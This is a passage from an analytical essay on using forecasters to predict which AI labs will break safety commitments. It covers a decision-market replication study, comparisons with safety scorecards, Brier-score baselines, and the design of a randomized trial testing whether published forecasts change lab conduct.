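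The closest precedent for choosing checks with a market comes from social science. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 researchers trade on whether 41 published findings would hold up in a new experiment. They then repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. Ten of the top 12 findings held up, compared with four of the bottom 12.

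That result suggests the 60% in the invented example is optimistic. Eight of the bottom 12 findings failed (67%), compared with 12 of all 26 that the researchers tested (46%). Using the market to select findings therefore raised the failure rate by a factor of about 1.4. The same factor would raise a 25% breach rate to 36%, so eight checks would find about three broken commitments instead of 4.8. That is still more than the two expected from random checks, and the forecasts need not be expensive. A simple survey of the same researchers had a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market, a difference that could easily be chance.

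Holzmeister and colleagues included two randomly chosen studies to give traders an incentive to bet honestly on every study. If a market determines which studies researchers repeat, and bets on the others never pay, people will trade only on studies they expect the researchers to choose. Because the random draw selected two of 17 studies, they multiplied its payoffs by 17/2 = 8.5. A sponsor can scale up a panel's prizes in the same way under random audits.

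An evaluator could do the same by using six of its eight checks on the commitments most at risk and two on commitments picked at random from the other 34. If 60% of the first six are broken, it would expect to find 3.6 breaches among them and about 0.4 in the random picks, for a total of 4.0 instead of 4.8, but it would also learn whether the forecasts are missing many breaches.

The ranking should also account for how much harm each breach would do. A 15% chance that a lab will fail to secure its model weights deserves more attention than a 60% chance that a report will be two days late, if the first breach would do ten times as much harm.

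### What a forecast adds to a scorecard

Scorecards already grade labs on safety. The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts reviewed public evidence and survey answers from the five companies that responded. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

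The Index can attract attention without anyone resolving a question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Experts can also grade things that would make poor forecasting questions, such as whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling very advanced AI.

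But the Index came out more than four months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. A forecast of whether Anthropic would weaken that commitment could have given people a chance to object beforehand. Forecasts can also distinguish between two commitments by the same lab, which an overall grade cannot.

Forecasts are also easier to prove wrong than grades. If forecasters give each of 40 commitments a 10% chance of being broken and labs break 20, the forecasts were bad. No such test exists for a C+, especially since each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has trouble distinguishing a secretive company from a careless one. Forecasters have the same problem unless auditors settle some of the questions.

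AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, shows how much work it takes to keep such grades current. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. The site also lists labs' commitments, but these don't affect the grades. A sponsor could draw forecasting questions from that list after checking that the commitments are still in force.

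Grades might predict breaches as well as forecasters do. If labs with an F break far more commitments than labs with a C, an evaluator could rely on the grades and save the cost of forecasting. Any trial should therefore include a forecast based only on each lab's latest grade.

### How to test the forecasts

Before the trial starts, the sponsor should publish the questions, the resolution criteria and the planned analysis, so that nobody can drop inconvenient questions later. Holzmeister and colleagues did this for all 41 studies before they collected any forecasts. The trial needs a panel or AI forecasters rather than an open market, because half of the forecasts have to stay secret and market prices are public.

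The forecasters should first have to beat someone who knows only the base rate. If labs break a quarter of their commitments, forecasting a 25% chance of a breach for every commitment gives a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The sponsor should set this rate from past records, since nobody would know the trial's own breach rate in advance.

In the invented example, suppose the forecasters give the eight riskiest commitments a 60% chance of a breach and each of the other 32 a 16.25% chance, and both figures prove accurate. Their Brier score is 0.157, only 0.031 better than the score from forecasting the base rate for every commitment, even though an evaluator who follows their ranking finds more than twice as many breaches. The sponsor should therefore report both measures.

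The share of correct yes-or-no predictions would be a misleading way to judge the forecasts. If labs keep three-quarters of their commitments, someone who always predicts "kept" will be right 75% of the time without identifying any breaches. For comparison, *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that four earlier markets on whether scientific findings would hold up were right 73% of the time, while surveys were right 66% of the time.

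To measure how early the warnings come, the sponsor could count a warning from the first day the forecast stays above 50% for a week. If that day is 1 March, the first news report of trouble appears on 20 March and the deadline is 1 April, the warning comes 19 days before the news report and 31 days before the deadline. A lower threshold would produce earlier warnings but more false alarms, so the sponsor should report both how early the warnings come and how many are false. In the invented example, a 50% threshold produces eight warnings, about three of them false.

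### Testing whether publication changes conduct

An accurate forecast might still have no effect on the labs. To find out, the sponsor would publish the forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the commitments, withhold the rest until the deadlines have passed, and compare how often labs break the commitments in each half. It should publish the questions for both halves, so that they differ only in whether the forecasts are public.

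The resolver has to look equally hard for breaches in both halves, ideally without knowing which forecasts were public. Otherwise a published warning might lead reporters to uncover more breaches, and publication would appear to make labs behave worse. The sponsor should count revised commitments separately, because a lab might respond to a warning by rewriting its promise. The sponsor should also exclude from the test any commitments where keeping a warning secret could endanger people.

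Forty commitments are far too few for such a trial. Suppose publication reduces the breach rate from 25% to 15%. With 20 commitments in each half, labs would on average break five of those with sealed forecasts and three of those with published ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting a reduction of this size with 80% probability would take about 250 commitments in each half.

The accuracy test needs a similar number of commitments. With 40, chance typically moves the measured difference in Brier scores by about 0.027, almost as much as the 0.031 advantage in the example. About 240 would give an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. They should all come from the half whose forecasts are sealed, since a published warning can prevent the breach it predicts. A trial with 500 commitments could therefore be large enough for both tests. Nine labs with 14 commitments each per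 round would provide 504 over four half-year rounds, if the sponsor can find that many with clear deadlines.

These figures assume that the commitments are independent of each other, but a lab that is short of staff may break several at once. Comparing commitments with published forecasts to those with sealed forecasts within the same lab removes much of this problem, because a bad half-year affects both groups.

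But spillover can distort comparisons within a lab. It occurs when a published forecast on one commitment affects how the lab treats another. The table shows three hypothetical responses to published forecasts by a lab that would break 25% of its commitments without them.

| Response to publication | Breaches, published half | Breaches, sealed half | Overall | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
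| The lab improves only where it sees a warning | 15% | 25% | 20% | 10 points |
| The lab improves on all its commitments | 15% | 15% | 15% | None |
| The lab moves staff to the published commitments | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20 points |

A simple comparison of the two halves would be badly wrong here, because it would show no benefit when publication helped most and the largest benefit when publication only moved the breaches elsewhere.

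The sponsor could avoid spillover within a lab by publishing either all or none of that lab's forecasts, but this would require a much larger trial. If the correlation between commitments at the same lab is 0.1, groups of 14 would raise the required number of commitments from 500 to about 1,150, a factor of 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. Even that may not be enough with only nine labs, since one unusual lab could change the result.

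A compromise is to randomly assign three labs in each round to have all their forecasts published, three to have half published and three to have none. If labs with half their forecasts published break a smaller share of the commitments whose forecasts are sealed than labs with none published, then publishing some forecasts probably helps labs keep their other commitments too. If they break a larger share, they may be neglecting commitments they weren't warned about. The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because labs will remember earlier warnings when the groups change, but it is too small to be conclusive.
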